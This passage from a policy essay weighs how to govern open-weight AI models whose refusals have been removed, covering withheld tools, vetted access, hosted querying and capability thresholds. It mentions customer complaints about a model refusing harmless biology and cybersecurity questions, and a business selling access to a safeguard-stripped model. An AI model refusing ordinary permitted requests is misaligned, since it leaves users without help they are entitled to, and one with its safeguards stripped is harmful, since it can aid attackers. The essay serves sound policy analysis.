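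Defenders have a good claim to use altered models for security testing, but this does not settle how they should get them. A hospital's security team can make its own copy or get one from a supplier that checks its customers. Restricting access is a weaker answer to the censorship argument, because a person who wants to write a poem about Taiwan without a company's permission should not have to prove a professional need. Developers could reduce this conflict by training their models to refuse less. Gizmodo reports that many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 complained about refusals of harmless questions on biology and cybersecurity, and the Palo Alto business seems to be targeting these customers.

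### Withholding the tool, vetting users and setting thresholds

An author can publish the findings and withhold the tool. OpenAI did roughly this with gpt-oss. Readers learned what they needed to judge the release, though they had to trust OpenAI's account of the experiment. An academic author can reduce the need for such trust by giving the code privately to reviewers and to a second team that repeats the work.

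Withholding a tool achieves less if the paper describes the method in full, because a coding assistant may be able to write the missing software. An author who is seriously worried would have to leave out part of the method too, as the NSABB first recommended for bird flu. Other scientists could then not check the work from the paper alone. Leaving out part of the method therefore makes sense only during a short notice period before a release, and only if the method is not already well known.

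Vetted access requires someone to decide who qualifies. The US government failed to set up such a system in time for two bird flu papers, but AI researchers have an easier technical task. Hugging Face already lets uploaders approve access requests by hand, which is enough for sharing an altered copy of an ordinary model with other laboratories. However, this approach excludes independent researchers unless somebody vouches for them, and a single approved user can leak the file.

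A safer arrangement is to let approved people question the altered model on a server its owner controls. NCITE did something similar when it brought laptops to Congress, where members could test the models without taking copies home. The server's owner can keep records, limit the subjects and cut off a user who seems dangerous. A commercial service could do the same, but the Palo Alto company advertised zero retention of what customers type and receive, according to the announcement Wright quotes. That protects customers' privacy but gives up much of the safety advantage of running the model on a server.

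A capability threshold would restrict altered copies of a model only if the model can do serious harm. The NSABB used a similar test when it asked whether a reader could soon build a virus that was both lethal and airborne. For AI, an evaluator could remove a model's safeguards and measure how well it attacks realistic computer networks or helps novices with a stand-in for biological work. Hosts could leave altered copies of weak models alone and limit access to copies of models above the threshold. Most role-playing and creative uses would be unaffected, because small models are good enough for them.

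Such thresholds work better for altered models than for tools. An evaluator can test an altered model directly, but a tool that is harmless with today's small models may work on a much more capable one next year. A host that applied a threshold to tools would have to review them again whenever a stronger open-weight model appeared.

The developer can apply a threshold before anyone else, as Z.ai did when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights over cybersecurity risk. It released them in August, and the Palo Alto business was selling access to an altered version before the month ended. A delay can give defenders time to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it, but it doesn't keep the model's refusals in place once the weights are public.
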